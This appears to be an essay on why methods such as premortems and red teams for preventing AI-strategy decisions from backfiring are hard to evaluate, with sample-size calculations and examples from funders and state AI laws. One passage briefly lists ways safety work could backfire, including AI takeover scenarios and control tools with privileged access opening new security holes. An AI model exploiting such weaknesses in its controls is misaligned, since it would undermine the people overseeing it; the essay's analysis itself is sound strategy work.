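# Why methods for preventing backfire in AI strategy are hard to evaluate

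## Backfire, and the methods meant to prevent it

People who worry about the dangers of artificial intelligence try to influence how it develops. For example, a foundation funds a new research group, a laboratory decides whether to publish a finding, a campaign backs a bill, or a government regulates the companies that train the largest models. Some of these AI strategy decisions backfire and increase the danger. Most procedures for catching such mistakes in time come from business, the armed forces and intelligence agencies. One of the best known is the premortem, in which a team assumes that its plan has failed and writes down the reasons.

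A hypothetical foundation plans to give $20 million to a new organisation that will test AI models for dangerous abilities before their release. The staff hold a premortem and list fifteen ways the grant could go wrong. The one that worries them all is that a laboratory might cite a clean test result to justify releasing a model that the tests could not assess. So the foundation adds a condition on how the organisation may word its results, and makes the grant. Five years later, the organisation is busy and respected, and nobody has noticed a laboratory misusing a result.

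The foundation cannot tell from its own records whether the premortem helped, because they do not show what would have happened without it. The condition may have prevented the abuse, or perhaps no laboratory would have tried it anyway and the condition only made the reports harder to read. If the staff had dropped the grant out of fear, they would have even less evidence, because there would be no organisation to examine.

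### What counts as backfire

An action backfires when it leaves its own goal worse off than if nobody had taken the action. The sign of an action is whether its overall effect on the goal is positive or negative, so an action that backfires has a negative sign. The comparison is with the counterfactual, meaning what would have happened under a different choice, and the situation beforehand is a poor guide to that. *Ways people trying to do good accidentally make things worse*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, gives the example of a first-year medical student who treats an injured pedestrian in the street. A passer-by who was about to call an ambulance sees that somebody has taken charge and walks on. The patient may end up better off than when the student arrived, but worse off than if a doctor had treated him.

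Whether a grant backfired depends on what the counterfactual includes. If it includes the foundation's next-best use for the $20 million, then every grant that was slightly worse than the alternative counts as a backfire, and the term stops being useful. It seems more sensible to exclude that alternative. The counterfactual should still include the other safety work that the new organisation's researchers would have done if they hadn't been hired away, since their departure is an effect of the grant. 80,000 Hours lists this kind of diversion among its six common ways of doing harm by accident.

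Backfire also differs slightly from accidental harm, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Accidental harm* describes as harm from the unforeseen effects of attempts to do good. A backfire can be foreseen, for example by a colleague who predicted it in writing. And much accidental harm is not backfire, because the action still helps its goal more than it hurts it.

Plain failure is also different from backfire. If the testing organisation hires badly, publishes nothing and closes, the foundation has lost its money and the danger from AI is about the same as before. An accepted harm is one that the foundation foresaw and judged to be outweighed by the benefits. For example, the tests may teach laboratories something about making models more capable, but the grant may still do more good than harm.

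Bad luck is harder to separate out, because it concerns the quality of the decision, while backfire concerns the result. A grant with a nine in ten chance of helping can still backfire, even though the decision to make it was sound. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Red Teaming Handbook* (2021) lists the error of confusing the two as outcome bias, the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out instead of by its quality at the time. 80,000 Hours sets such cases aside because, it argues, nobody can do anything about them. Anyone evaluating a method cannot set them aside so easily, since an unlucky backfire and a careless one can look the same from the outside. A single backfire or success after a premortem is therefore weak evidence about whether premortems work.

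The definition is harder to apply to an action that helps at first and does harm later. Suppose the testing organisation catches two dangerous models in its first three years, and both laboratories delay their releases. By the fourth year, regulators treat a pass as proof of safety and have let their other checks lapse, and then a dangerous model passes. This pattern is common enough that the US Army's school for red teamers, the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies, has an exercise for spotting it. The school's *Red Team Handbook* takes the idea, called "shifting the burden", from the management writer Peter Senge. A fix relieves the symptom while the underlying problem grows and people become less able to solve it properly. Senge's example is a man who drinks to cope with stress when he needs to work less.

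Whether the grant backfired depends on what the goal was and up to what date its effects count. If the foundation wanted to hold off dangerous releases until a law came into force in year three, the grant succeeded. If it wanted to lower the chance of catastrophe over thirty years, the late harm may well outweigh the early good, making the net effect negative even though an honest evaluator in year three would have recorded a success. The definition therefore requires the decision-maker to write down the goal and the horizon before acting, since afterwards it is too easy to pick the horizon that makes the result look best.

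### Why the worry is a live one

Holden Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety work, and has since joined the AI company Anthropic. In 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview published in October 2025, Rob Wiblin asked him whether a well-defined AI safety project could be, say, 60 per cent likely to do good, or whether the odds were more like 51 to 49. Karnofsky thought they were worse than 51 to 49. He said the figure gets closer to "50+ε%", or barely above even, as one learns about more considerations.

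His example was alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. A promising technique might draw people away from another approach that would have worked. Or it might succeed and convince everyone that they have solved more of the problem than they have. Wiblin added that a small group might use it to seize power. Karnofsky also thinks AI is unusual in how directly its factions oppose one another. In global health, nearly everybody wants fewer children to die of preventable diseases, whereas in AI, some coalition is trying to do the opposite of whatever you are trying to do.

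This estimate is one experienced person's judgment, with no data behind it, and Karnofsky qualified it a good deal. The odds were near even largely because he was considering effects on the whole long-run future, and by that standard he would put malaria nets near 50/50 too. He agreed that 60/40 is more reasonable for narrower aims. He also expected that doubling all the work in the field at once would do better than 51 to 49, because the errors of individual projects partly cancel out. And he still considers AI probably the most important thing to work on. But even at 60/40, a funder would want a method for telling helpful projects from harmful ones.

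Rough arithmetic shows how much such a method could help or hurt. If 51 projects each do one unit of good and 49 each do one unit of harm, the total is a gain of 2. A method that stopped only five harmful projects would raise the gain to 7. A method that scared people off only five good projects would turn it into a loss of 3. Real projects differ enormously in size, so the effect could be even larger. A common claim is that the best charitable projects do orders of magnitude more good than average ones. Kokotajlo and Oprea (2020) argue in *Counterproductive Altruism* that the reasons for believing this also suggest that some counterproductive projects do orders of magnitude more harm.

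*A brief list of ways AI safety efforts could be net negative* (Schmied, 2026) lists eight possible harms that seemed serious to Schmied. They fall under roughly four mechanisms.

Safety work can speed up AI development. Critics have said this about reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's ratings of its outputs. RLHF's net effect is still disputed. Critics now say the same about interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, and about tests like the ones in the foundation's grant. Schmied adds that safety activity contributed, in varying degrees, to the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

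Safety research can also reassure people who ought to stay worried. Companies can cite weak or misleading research as evidence that their models are safe. Anthony DiGiovanni's *Quotes*, a collection of recent statements on backfire, includes a stronger argument from the writer Wei Dai that applies even to good research. Dai argues that company leaders will hold a model back over problems they can understand. If those problems are solved, they will release it sooner, while the obscure problems remain and there is less time left to work on them. Schmied's concern that growth and professionalisation will erode the field's integrity probably belongs here too, since a less honest field would produce more false reassurance.

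A third group of harms involves politics and power. Bad regulation can make things worse, and activists can turn people against their own cause. Rules that concentrate AI in a few hands make authoritarian control easier, while rules that spread it widely make misuse easier. DiGiovanni quotes Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, as saying that a handful of companies is easier to coordinate and regulate, but that very few people then end up with a very powerful technology. Schmied even suggests that a takeover by humans might be worse than one by AI, in which case work that prevents only an AI takeover could do harm.

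Strict control of AI systems might also create an adversarial relationship with them. If their welfare turns out to matter morally, controlling them could itself be a serious wrong.

Schmied does not say how often any of this has happened. He guesses, with about 60 per cent confidence, that AI safety work has been net positive so far, but he holds that number very loosely. The list is also incomplete. A commenter on the LessWrong copy points out that security software with privileged access has a long history of opening new holes for attackers, and that tools for controlling AI could do the same. Schmied remarks in the same discussion that all eight items were familiar, in principle, several years ago.

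In a premortem, a team could copy down the eight risks in ten minutes, but it is much harder to say which of them will affect this particular grant and whether the harm would exceed the good. DiGiovanni doubts that anyone can weigh the harm against the good without making an arbitrary judgment.

### The methods

A backfire-prevention method is a structured procedure that people follow before acting, in order to find ways the action could backfire and then change or drop it. The premortem is the most exactly specified of the simple ones. Klein (2007), in *Performing a Project Premortem*, set it out for business teams, and UFMCS added some follow-up for military planners. Put together, the procedure runs like this:

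1. The leader briefs the team on the plan.
2. The leader announces that the plan has failed spectacularly.
3. For several minutes each person writes down, alone, every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons that would normally be impolitic to mention.
4. Each person in turn reads out one reason, beginning with the project manager, until the group has recorded them all. Nobody comments, and UFMCS rules out even nods and groans.
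5. The project manager goes through the list for ways to strengthen the plan. In the Army version every cause of failure gets an owner, who drafts a change to deal with it.
6. The team keeps the list and returns to it as the work proceeds.

Klein thinks people keep their doubts to themselves during planning, and that asking them to imagine the plan has failed makes it safe to voice those doubts. He describes a session on software for planning military air campaigns. A man who had sat silent through a long kickoff meeting wrote that one of the algorithms would take hours on the laptops used in the field. The developers already had a faster version but had been reluctant to mention it. The team switched to it, and Klein reports that the project was highly successful. He also cites a 1989 experiment as showing that this kind of imagining improves people's ability to identify correct reasons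 by 30 per cent. However, Jason Collins notes in *The premortem* that the experimenters counted the reasons but did not assess their quality.

A red team is a group that rigorously challenges an organisation's plans and assumptions. AI companies mostly use the phrase for attacks on a model to expose its faults, but in strategy the target is the plan. The Ministry of Defence thinks a separate team does this best, but warns that such teams take time to assemble. The foundation might pay three outsiders for a week to argue that the grant will do harm.

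A devil's advocate does something similar with one person. Pope Sixtus V created the office in the late sixteenth century to help the Church vet candidates for sainthood. According to the CIA's *Instituting Devil's Advocacy in IC Analysis after October 1973 War*, American intelligence officials tried to set up a similar programme after the 1973 Arab-Israeli war. The advocate argues against the plan whether or not he believes the argument, which protects him socially but also makes him easier to ignore.

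Staff using a downside checklist work from harms that other people have already identified. The six harms that 80,000 Hours describes could serve as a checklist: making mistakes through inexperience or poor judgement, damaging the field's reputation, diverting money and people, making early choices that prove hard to undo, discouraging others from doing the same work better, and making the field harder to coordinate. The charity illustrates several of these from its own past. For example, it promoted high-earning careers in order to donate, partly because the idea brought easy publicity, and years later many people still thought this was its main advice.

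Outside consultation means taking the plan to informed people who have no stake in it. The main argument for it is the unilateralist's curse, a term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Suppose ten funders each estimate the value of a project that would do harm. Even if their estimates are right on average, some will be too high, and the project goes ahead as soon as the most optimistic funder pays for it. 80,000 Hours therefore advises dropping a project if, after discussion, a significant minority of informed people expect it to do significant harm. People who merely find it unimpressive do not count towards that minority.

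Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) comes from intelligence work, where analysts call such step-by-step aids to judgment structured analytic techniques. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce) describes how the analyst lists every plausible explanation of a situation, checks each piece of evidence against all of them, and concentrates on the evidence against the weaker ones. The original eight-step version, in Richards Heuer's *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, also leaves a record of how the analyst reached the conclusion. ACH tests explanations of a situation rather than plans, so it helps only where a plan depends on such an explanation. The foundation might use it to assess whether laboratories have welcomed its testing organisation out of real caution, for the publicity, or in the hope of preventing regulation.

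### From method to outcome

For any of these methods to do good, four things have to happen in order:

method used → risks found → plan changed or dropped → outcome in the world improved

Any step in this chain can fail. The foundation's staff may hold the premortem and miss the risk that matters, or identify it and do nothing about it. They may change the grant and make it worse, for instance by adding a condition so burdensome that the best candidate to run the organisation turns the job down. They may also drop a grant that would have done a great deal of good. 80,000 Hours worries that its own article could encourage this kind of overcaution, since the people most likely to heed advice on caution are the ones who least need it.

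A method works only if the last link holds on balance, meaning that the changes it prompts lead to better outcomes overall, counting the good plans it spoils as well as the plans it improves. Evidence about the earlier links is much easier to get. For example, the risks listed on a whiteboard are easy to count, but their number is a proxy outcome, a measurable stand-in for the result one cares about. Klein's laptop story gives good evidence for the first three links, since the team held the session, found a fault and changed the software. The project also succeeded, but Klein can't know whether somebody would have noticed the slow laptops in testing a month later anyway.

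Intelligence agencies have far more analysts and cases than any AI funder, but they have not made much more progress in evaluating their methods. When Artner and colleagues interviewed managers and analysts in 2014, they found no agency that routinely measured how structured techniques affected the quality of its analysis, even though use of the techniques had grown greatly since the intelligence failures over Iraqi weapons. They wrote that this is difficult partly because a reviewer has to judge whether the analysts would have reached the same conclusion without the techniques.

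An AI funder faces that difficulty and several more. It makes few large decisions, and they differ too much to easily compare those that went through a premortem with those that did not. The results arrive years later, often after the staff have had to choose their methods for the next round. Nobody can observe what would have happened if the funder had chosen differently. Even when the consequences are visible, informed people disagree about whether an action helped or harmed.

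## Too few decisions to compare

The obvious way to test a premortem is to take two groups of decisions, one that went through it and one that did not, and see which group backfired less often. A short argument suggests that AI strategy offers too little material for this:

1. A comparison needs many similar decisions to detect a realistic fall in the backfire rate.
2. Major AI strategy decisions are few, and they differ a great deal from one another.
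3. So a comparison of backfire rates cannot show whether a method works.

The first premise is mostly arithmetic and holds unless the method's effect is very large. The second is true of the largest decisions, but it needs more checking because some funders now make hundreds of ordinary grants.

In *Reality is often underpowered*, Lewis (2019) recalls two cancers from his time as a doctor. One was a childhood leukaemia common enough that hospitals could offer a large share of patients a place in a randomised trial, and researchers were testing refinements such as whether a milder treatment would work as well. The other affects a handful of people worldwide each year. The leading expert on it treated patients based on first principles and a few case reports, and did not know whether the disease was untreatable or an effective drug was still undiscovered. Lewis thinks many of the problems effective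 altruists work on are closer to the rare cancer.

### How many decisions a test needs

Suppose that one in five major grants backfires, and that a premortem halves the rate to one in ten. Nobody knows the true rates, but halving them would be a large effect for an exercise that takes an afternoon. If a foundation made ten grants with a premortem and ten without, it would expect one backfire in the first group and two in the second. A gap of that size often arises by chance, so the foundation would learn very little from the comparison.

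Statisticians describe this weakness as low power. The power of a study is the probability that it will detect an effect that really exists. A study can also make the opposite mistake and find an effect where there is none. According to Hickey, Grant and colleagues (2018), in *Statistical primer*, an introduction written for heart surgeons, researchers conventionally hold the risk of a false alarm to 5 per cent (or 1 per cent) and aim for power of 80 or 90 per cent. With a 5 per cent test that looks for a difference in either direction, and 80 per cent power, the number of decisions needed in each group is roughly:

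n = [1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the backfire rates without and with the method, and p̄ is their average. The 1.96 comes from the 5 per cent false-alarm rate and the 0.842 from the 80 per cent power. For a fall from 20 to 10 per cent, the average is 15 per cent, and the sum goes:

- first term: 1.96 × √(2 × 0.15 × 0.85) = 0.990
- second term: 0.842 × √(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.421
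- n = (0.990 + 0.421)² ÷ 0.1² ≈ 199

The foundation would therefore need about 199 decisions with a premortem and 199 without, or 398 in all. If the premortem cut the rate to 5 per cent, preventing three backfires in four, it would still need about 76 in each group. The same formula gives these figures for other rates:

| Backfire rate without the method | Backfire rate with it | Decisions needed in each group |
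|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 58 |
| 20% | 5% | 76 |
| 20% | 10% | 199 |
| 10% | 5% | 435 |
| 2% | 1% | 2,319 |

The top row reflects Holden Karnofsky's view that a typical AI safety project is about as likely to do harm as good. If he is right, backfires are common, and the effect of a method that halved them would be easier to detect. But those backfires would also be the hardest to recognise, and every mistake about whether a decision backfired increases the number of decisions needed.

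With only ten decisions in each group, a method that halved the backfire rate from 20 to 10 per cent would produce a statistically significant result about 1 per cent of the time. Even if none of the ten premortem grants backfired, at least five of the other ten would have to backfire for the difference to be significant under the standard exact test for small samples.

The 5 per cent level is only a convention, and a funder might reasonably accept a weaker standard. But a funder that tested only for improvement, and tolerated a one in five chance of endorsing a useless method, would still need 72 decisions in each group. The argument's first premise fails only for very large effects. A method that cut backfires from 80 per cent to 5 per cent would be detectable with about half a dozen decisions in each group, but there is no reason to expect a premortem to have an effect that large.

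### What ten decisions can show

A significance test gives a yes-or-no result, and with ten decisions the result is nearly always no. The Bayesian approach estimates how much the cases should change someone's belief, so even a small sample provides some evidence.

Suppose the foundation holds premortems on ten grants and wants to know whether its backfire rate has fallen to 10 per cent or is still 20 per cent. A grant that does not backfire is slightly more likely at the lower rate (0.9 against 0.8), so each one multiplies the odds in favour of that rate by 1.125. A backfire is half as likely at the lower rate, so each one halves the odds. Ten grants with one backfire give odds of 1.125⁹ × 0.5, or about 1.4 to 1, in favour of the lower rate. With no backfires, the odds are 1.125¹⁰, or about 3.2 to 1.

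Someone who began undecided would end up 59 per cent confident in the lower rate after one backfire and 76 per cent confident after none. This evidence is useful but fragile, because one backfire cancels out about six decisions without one. If two reviewers disagree about whether a single grant backfired, they disagree about most of the evidence. Even if the premortem did nothing and the true rate stayed at 20 per cent, the foundation would have about a one in nine chance of seeing no backfires. If the rate had fallen to 10 per cent, it would typically take around 80 decisions to reach odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower rate.

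Even these odds are too favourable to the method, because they concern the backfire rate and not its cause. The foundation can use them to judge premortems only if it already knows that its rate would otherwise have been 20 per cent. A foundation that picks safe projects would have a good record with or without premortems.

A clean record is also poor evidence about kinds of harm that have not happened yet. In *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*, Mossel and Ohannessian (2019) study the chance that the next observation will be of a type absent from the sample so far. They prove that no procedure can reliably estimate this chance to within a given percentage of its true value without an assumption about the shape of the distribution. So if the worst backfires in AI strategy are of unfamiliar kinds, even a hundred uneventful grants provide little evidence about how likely those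 backfires are without such an assumption.

### Decisions that rise and fall together

The calculations so far treat decisions as independent. But AI strategy decisions share funders, staff and events, so they tend to go right or wrong together.

According to rough figures in *ai safety funder bulletin*, a 2026 directory of funders, Coefficient Giving gave about $400 million of the roughly $550 million that the listed funders gave in 2025. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, published in September 2026, says that a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. If those two people share a mistaken view, for example about how laboratories will use safety test results, the mistake could affect dozens of grants.

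Laws are linked in the same way. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, reports that an executive order of December 2025 threatened US states with lawsuits, and possibly with the loss of federal broadband money, over burdensome AI laws. By 1 July 2026, 29 states had passed AI laws that year, compared with 39 by the same date in 2025, and the laws had shifted towards subjects the order exempted, such as child safety. Brennen says the federal pressure may have caused this. If it did, one event affected many bills, and a researcher who counted each bill as independent evidence would be overconfident.

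If n decisions come in batches of m, and the correlation between outcomes within a batch is r, a standard correction gives the equivalent number of independent decisions as n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r). For example, 200 grants in ten batches of 20, with a weak correlation of 0.1, provide only as much information as about 69 independent grants.

This correction applies when everything in a batch gets the same treatment, as when one funder holds premortems on all its grants and another on none. If each funder used the method on half its grants, a shared shock would hit both halves and largely cancel out of the comparison. The loss therefore depends a good deal on how organisations adopt the method, and at present they mostly adopt it across the whole organisation.

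### Careful groups choose careful methods

Organisations that hold premortems are probably more careful in other ways too. They may check references, consult more widely and turn down vague proposals. Suppose careful organisations have a backfire rate of 10 per cent and careless ones 20 per cent, that only the careful ones hold premortems, and that premortems have no effect. A researcher who collected 199 decisions from each group would have an 80 per cent chance of finding a statistically significant benefit that premortems did not cause, and a larger sample would increase that chance.

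The bias can also make premortems look harmful. If a foundation runs them only on the plans that already worry it, those plans may backfire more often than the rest.

Researchers who cannot randomise usually try to pair each case that had the treatment with a similar one that did not. Hickey and colleagues point out that such a study has to start with a larger sample, because some cases will have no match. In AI strategy, many cases would have no match. The founding of OpenAI has no obvious one, and nobody has a good measure of how careful a foundation is. Deciding at random which plans get a premortem would remove the bias that matching is meant to reduce, but there would still be too few cases.

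The shortage of decisions matters more when teams use a method half-heartedly. In a large trial of two kinds of heart bypass that Hickey and colleagues describe, 16.4 per cent of the patients assigned to the newer operation did not receive it. Teams can skip a premortem more easily than surgeons can skip part of an operation, for instance by listing three harmless risks and stopping there. If a quarter of the teams did that, a method that would have cut backfires from 20 to 10 per cent would cut them only to 12.5 per cent, and the required sample would rise from 199 decisions per group to 379.

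### Widening the reference class

One reply to this argument is that researchers could widen the reference class, which is the set of past cases they treat as similar enough to learn from. They could look beyond $20 million grants for testing AI models and include all grants by AI funders, all technology laws, or every large project that a company or government has ever planned.

State AI laws show what a broader comparison gains and loses. Brennen counts 159 AI laws passed by US states in 2025 and another 109 in the first half of 2026. The count depends on what qualifies. *84 New State AI Laws Signal Growing Momentum for Child Safety* (2026), a report by the advocacy group Transparency Coalition, counts only 84 for the same half-year. Many of those laws deal with chatbots that talk to children or insurers that use AI to decide claims, and one group of measures affirms that public school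 teachers must be human. Only California, New York and Illinois have adopted safety frameworks for the most powerful models. A campaign that wants to know whether a premortem would improve its frontier-safety bill therefore has only three closely similar laws to learn from, unless it includes the hundred or more that mostly resemble its bill in name.

Using the larger class adds cases, which reduces random error but not the error that comes from studying dissimilar cases. Suppose premortems are good at catching drafting mistakes, which cause most of the trouble with ordinary laws, but bad at predicting how AI companies will respond to a rule. A study of 400 ordinary laws would then find a clear benefit that the campaign would be wrong to expect. To cope with a small sample, Hickey and colleagues recommend both pooling patients with other hospitals and narrowing the range of patients. Both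 can help, but pooling can make the patients less alike, and narrowing the range leaves fewer of them.

Companies that buy other companies face a similar problem. Haleblian and Finkelstein studied 449 acquisitions in *The Influence of Organizational Acquisition Experience on Acquisition Performance* and found a U-shaped relationship between a buyer's experience and its results. Buyers with a little experience did worse than those with none, but results improved again with more experience. Buyers also did better when a new target resembled their earlier ones. This fits the idea that a firm applies lessons from its first deal to a second that is too different. An AI funder could make the same mistake by borrowing lessons from unlike cases, and it may never make enough large grants for its results to improve with experience.

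### Counting ordinary grants

A funder could instead stay within AI safety and count its small decisions, which are more numerous than the argument's second premise suggests. For 2025, the *ai safety funder bulletin* lists 226 AI safety grants by Coefficient Giving, 234 by the open funding platform Manifund, 89 by Jaan Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund and 27 by Schmidt Sciences. At that pace, Coefficient Giving alone would make 398 grants in under two years. Its 2025 grants, split into two equal groups, would be enough to detect a fall in the backfire rate from 20 per cent to about 7 per cent.

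But somebody has to find out what happened to each grant. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, searched for public information on 23 grants at least two years after the fund had made them. He judged that eleven had gone as well as expected or better and that six had been disappointing. He found too little information to judge the other six, which had received 36 per cent of the money. If other funders' grants are as hard to judge, getting 398 usable verdicts would take about 540 grants. Sempere's categories run from "more successful than expected" to "not successful", with no category for a grant that did harm. He was assessing success, and a search for backfire would probably have left more grants unjudged.

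Any one small grant is also unlikely to backfire. A modest grant for videos about AI alignment, like those Sempere reviewed, will usually do some good or have little effect. If only 2 per cent of such grants backfire, a funder would need over 2,300 in each group to detect a method that halved the rate. The funder may also learn little from a low rate among small grants about the large ones, where most of the potential damage lies. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single alignment research organisation. This is its largest AI safety grant and equals about two fifths of its estimated giving to the whole field in 2025, according to the funder directory. A premortem that improved 200 small grants but missed a fatal flaw in that one could easily do less good than a premortem that caught the flaw but improved none of the small grants.

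The number of large grants is growing, though. Coefficient Giving expects to commit over $1 billion to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2026. Most of the grants above $20 million that it has made for global catastrophic risks, a category that includes biosecurity, also date from 2026. This growth weakens the second premise a little more each year, but grants made in a rush under one strategy are also likely to succeed or fail together.

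Evaluators could count even smaller units, since each grant has many results. Prieto (2022), in *How Accurate Are Our Predictions?*, reports that staff at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) had recorded 2,850 predictions about grants across all its causes. By March 2022, 1,345 had come due and staff had scored 743 as true or false. The charity evaluator GiveWell (2024) made 660 forecasts about its grants between 2021 and 2023, of which 198 had results when it reviewed them.

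With samples this large, Open Philanthropy could learn that events its staff had rated at least 90 per cent likely happened only slightly more than half the time. But a typical prediction concerned whether a grantee would hire analysts within three months or open offices in two more European countries. A testing organisation could meet every such milestone and still give laboratories false reassurance. Each grant also had three to eight predictions, so the predictions are far from independent, and the person who made a prediction usually scored it.

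### Learning more from each case

The remaining reply is to study each case more closely instead of relying on numbers. The classic statement is *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991), which examines how organisations learn when they have few events to learn from. One approach it describes is to attend to more of an event's details and interpret the event in several ways. Another is to study things that nearly happened, or to imagine how history might have gone differently. For example, an airline that has never had a collision can learn from the occasions when two of its planes nearly collided.

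The foundation from the previous section could do this with its testing grant. Suppose its staff interview people at a laboratory and learn that the publicity team drafted an announcement calling a model safe because a test had found no problems. A lawyer then noticed the foundation's condition on wording, and the team dropped the claim. One case is too few for a significance test, but it links the premortem to a specific change in the grant, and that change to a specific harm that did not occur. Its value for evaluation lies in the documents, which someone hostile to premortems could check.

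A close study of this kind can show that a harm is possible, or that a method once caught it, but not how often the method catches harms. The next team can still add that harm to its checklist. With enough cases to choose from, people can find support for either view of a method, such as a premortem that saved a project or one that wasted a week. March and colleagues warn that the methods they observed guarantee neither valid knowledge nor better performance.

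Later research on bank mergers suggests the danger is real. Zollo (2005), in *Superstitious Learning Revisited*, argues that experience builds both competence and confidence, and that confidence can grow faster than competence when managers cannot tell how well their past decisions turned out. They treat the number of deals they have done as a measure of their skill. In a sample of US bank mergers, acquisitions performed worse when managers considered their previous ones more successful.

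That pattern alone might be regression to the mean, since a more ordinary result tends to follow an unusually good run. So Zollo also checked whether the relationship weakened with experience, as it should if real learning were taking place, and found that it grew stronger. The parallel with AI funders is inexact, because a merger at least produces accounts that somebody can inspect later. If anything, a funder that has run ten premortems has even less evidence to correct its confidence.

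Zollo found the effect was much weaker in banks whose past mergers were more varied and in banks that systematically discussed and wrote down their lessons. A funder can't do much about the variety of its grants, but before each decision it can record which risks the premortem raised, which of them changed the plan, and what the staff would have done without the premortem.

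## Results that arrive after years

Keeping such records takes little work, but a funder can use them only once it knows how its decisions turned out. In the earlier example, the worst consequence of the foundation's testing grant came in year four. That is not long compared with medicine, where researchers follow some patients for decades. But the foundation also has to wait for somebody to discover the consequence, and then for people to agree on whether it makes the grant a mistake.

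### Three delays

How long the effects take to occur depends on the goal. The foundation can finish evaluating a case with a three-year goal in year three, but if the goal is thirty years away, most of the effects will come too late for its present staff to learn from them.

Waiting for the effects to become visible may add years to an evaluation. A laboratory decides in a private meeting how to use a clean test result, and the foundation may hear about it much later from a leak or a court filing. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* describes a similar problem. A proper experiment would have meant waiting at least ten years for each study's results, so the researcher looked for past forecasts to score instead. Many were too vague to mark as right or wrong. Open Philanthropy adds that even a precise forecast can be impossible to check if the necessary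 information is private, untrustworthy or no longer reliably measured. A foundation that wants to know in 2031 how laboratories used its grantee's results should therefore pay somebody to keep track from 2026.

The last delay, which may never end, runs until informed people settle on a sign verdict, meaning a judgment, made afterwards, that an action helped or harmed its goal. A new laboratory goes on having effects for as long as its staff, former staff and imitators are at work, so a verdict that looks firm in year ten can change in year fifteen. New facts about the original decision also come out, and people who agree on the facts can still weigh them differently, as they do with RLHF. Even when an event establishes that a harm occurred, nobody can be sure that the verdict is final. An evaluator therefore has to choose a closing date, preferably before knowing which date would make the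 method look good.

### How many lessons fit into a decade

The number of times a funder can use a method, see how the decisions turned out and revise it is roughly the number of years it works on the problem divided by the number of years results take to arrive. If results take five years, a decade allows two rounds. The funder revises its premortem in year five and learns in year ten how the revised version did. It can then revise the method again, but checking that revision would take another five years.

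Even two rounds per decade is too high an estimate, because it assumes that the funder makes the whole batch of decisions on one day. At its 2025 pace, Coefficient Giving would take about 1.8 years to make the 398 decisions in the earlier calculation. The last results would arrive in year 6.8. If collecting the verdicts took another year, the first revision would come in year 7.8, which leaves time for only one round per decade.

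A funder makes grants every year, so after the first five years it also gets results every year. Its evidence grows, but each batch of results concerns the premortem as staff ran it five years earlier. At the same pace, the funder would make about 1,130 more grants before it had five-year results on the first one.

A good deal changes between a decision and its results. Staff drop steps from the premortem or add new ones. If a fifth of them leave each year, only about a third of the original team is still there after five years. The technology changes even more. A foundation that reviewed its December 2021 grants in December 2026 would be judging decisions made almost a year before the release of ChatGPT. If its backfire rate had fallen between rounds of grants, it would not know whether to credit the revised method, the new staff or a different set of problems. It could find out by using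 the old and new versions of the method in the same years, but then it would have to divide an already small number of grants between them.

### One author's changing verdict

Few people go back and grade what they wrote about AI strategy. One exception concerns a 2022 post by an OpenAI employee. It sorted common beliefs about the company into accurate ones and misconceptions, then gave the author's opinions, including that OpenAI's leaders cared about reducing existential risk (the risk of human extinction or a comparable permanent disaster), that disagreements over the company's strategy were largely about facts, and that OpenAI was a great place to work on reducing that risk.

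Suppose a funder had relied on those opinions when it decided to help safety researchers find jobs at OpenAI. An evaluator who used the author's later reviews to judge that decision would have recorded something different each time:

| Date of review | The author's view | What the evaluator would have recorded |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | The post was useful but somewhat out of date, and readers found it more defensive than intended | A sound basis for the decision |
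| May 2024 | The factual points held up, but two opinions did not, and the overall thrust seemed off | Good facts, doubtful judgment |
| March 2026 | Many claims no longer hold, the author has dropped many of the opinions, and readers should be wary of misleading statements from the company's leaders | A basis nobody should rely on |

The last entry mostly concerns what OpenAI had become by 2026, though it looks like the biggest reversal. The author still roughly endorsed the May 2024 review's assessment of whether the claims were true in 2022, with a somewhat more negative slant. The author had mainly changed their mind about the past in that review, becoming less sure what the leaders had believed or cared about. An evaluator who treated the 2026 withdrawal as proof of bad judgment in 2022 would be blaming the author for changes that came later.

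The reason the verdict changed is also unclear. New information may explain it, but by May 2024 the author had also been out of the company for more than a year, and people often see a former employer differently. Readers of the post suggested that such verdicts may also be delayed because some former employees had signed agreements not to criticise OpenAI and so could not share what they knew.

None of the three reviews covers whether the post led anyone to a worse decision. The author mainly judged its accuracy, and in May 2024 still thought it had been good to publish the post and start a discussion. One case cannot show how often verdicts change, and this one is memorable because the verdict changed so much. But it does show that an evaluation after one or two years can differ from one after four, even when the same well-informed person makes both.

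### Foresight over long horizons

The delays would matter less if people could reliably foresee distant effects, since a funder could then act on the risks a premortem raised without waiting to see whether they came true. There is little evidence on whether people can do this. Most research on forecasting covers short horizons because scientists don't want to wait fifty years for their results, as *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Astral Codex Ten blog, November 2026) points out. The post calls one study of 25-year forecasts the "lone bright spot".

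*Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) scored predictions made in 1988 and 1997. Forecasters had estimated the chance that various countries would declare themselves nuclear powers within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group had also estimated the chance that various borders would change. The study used the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), so lower is better.

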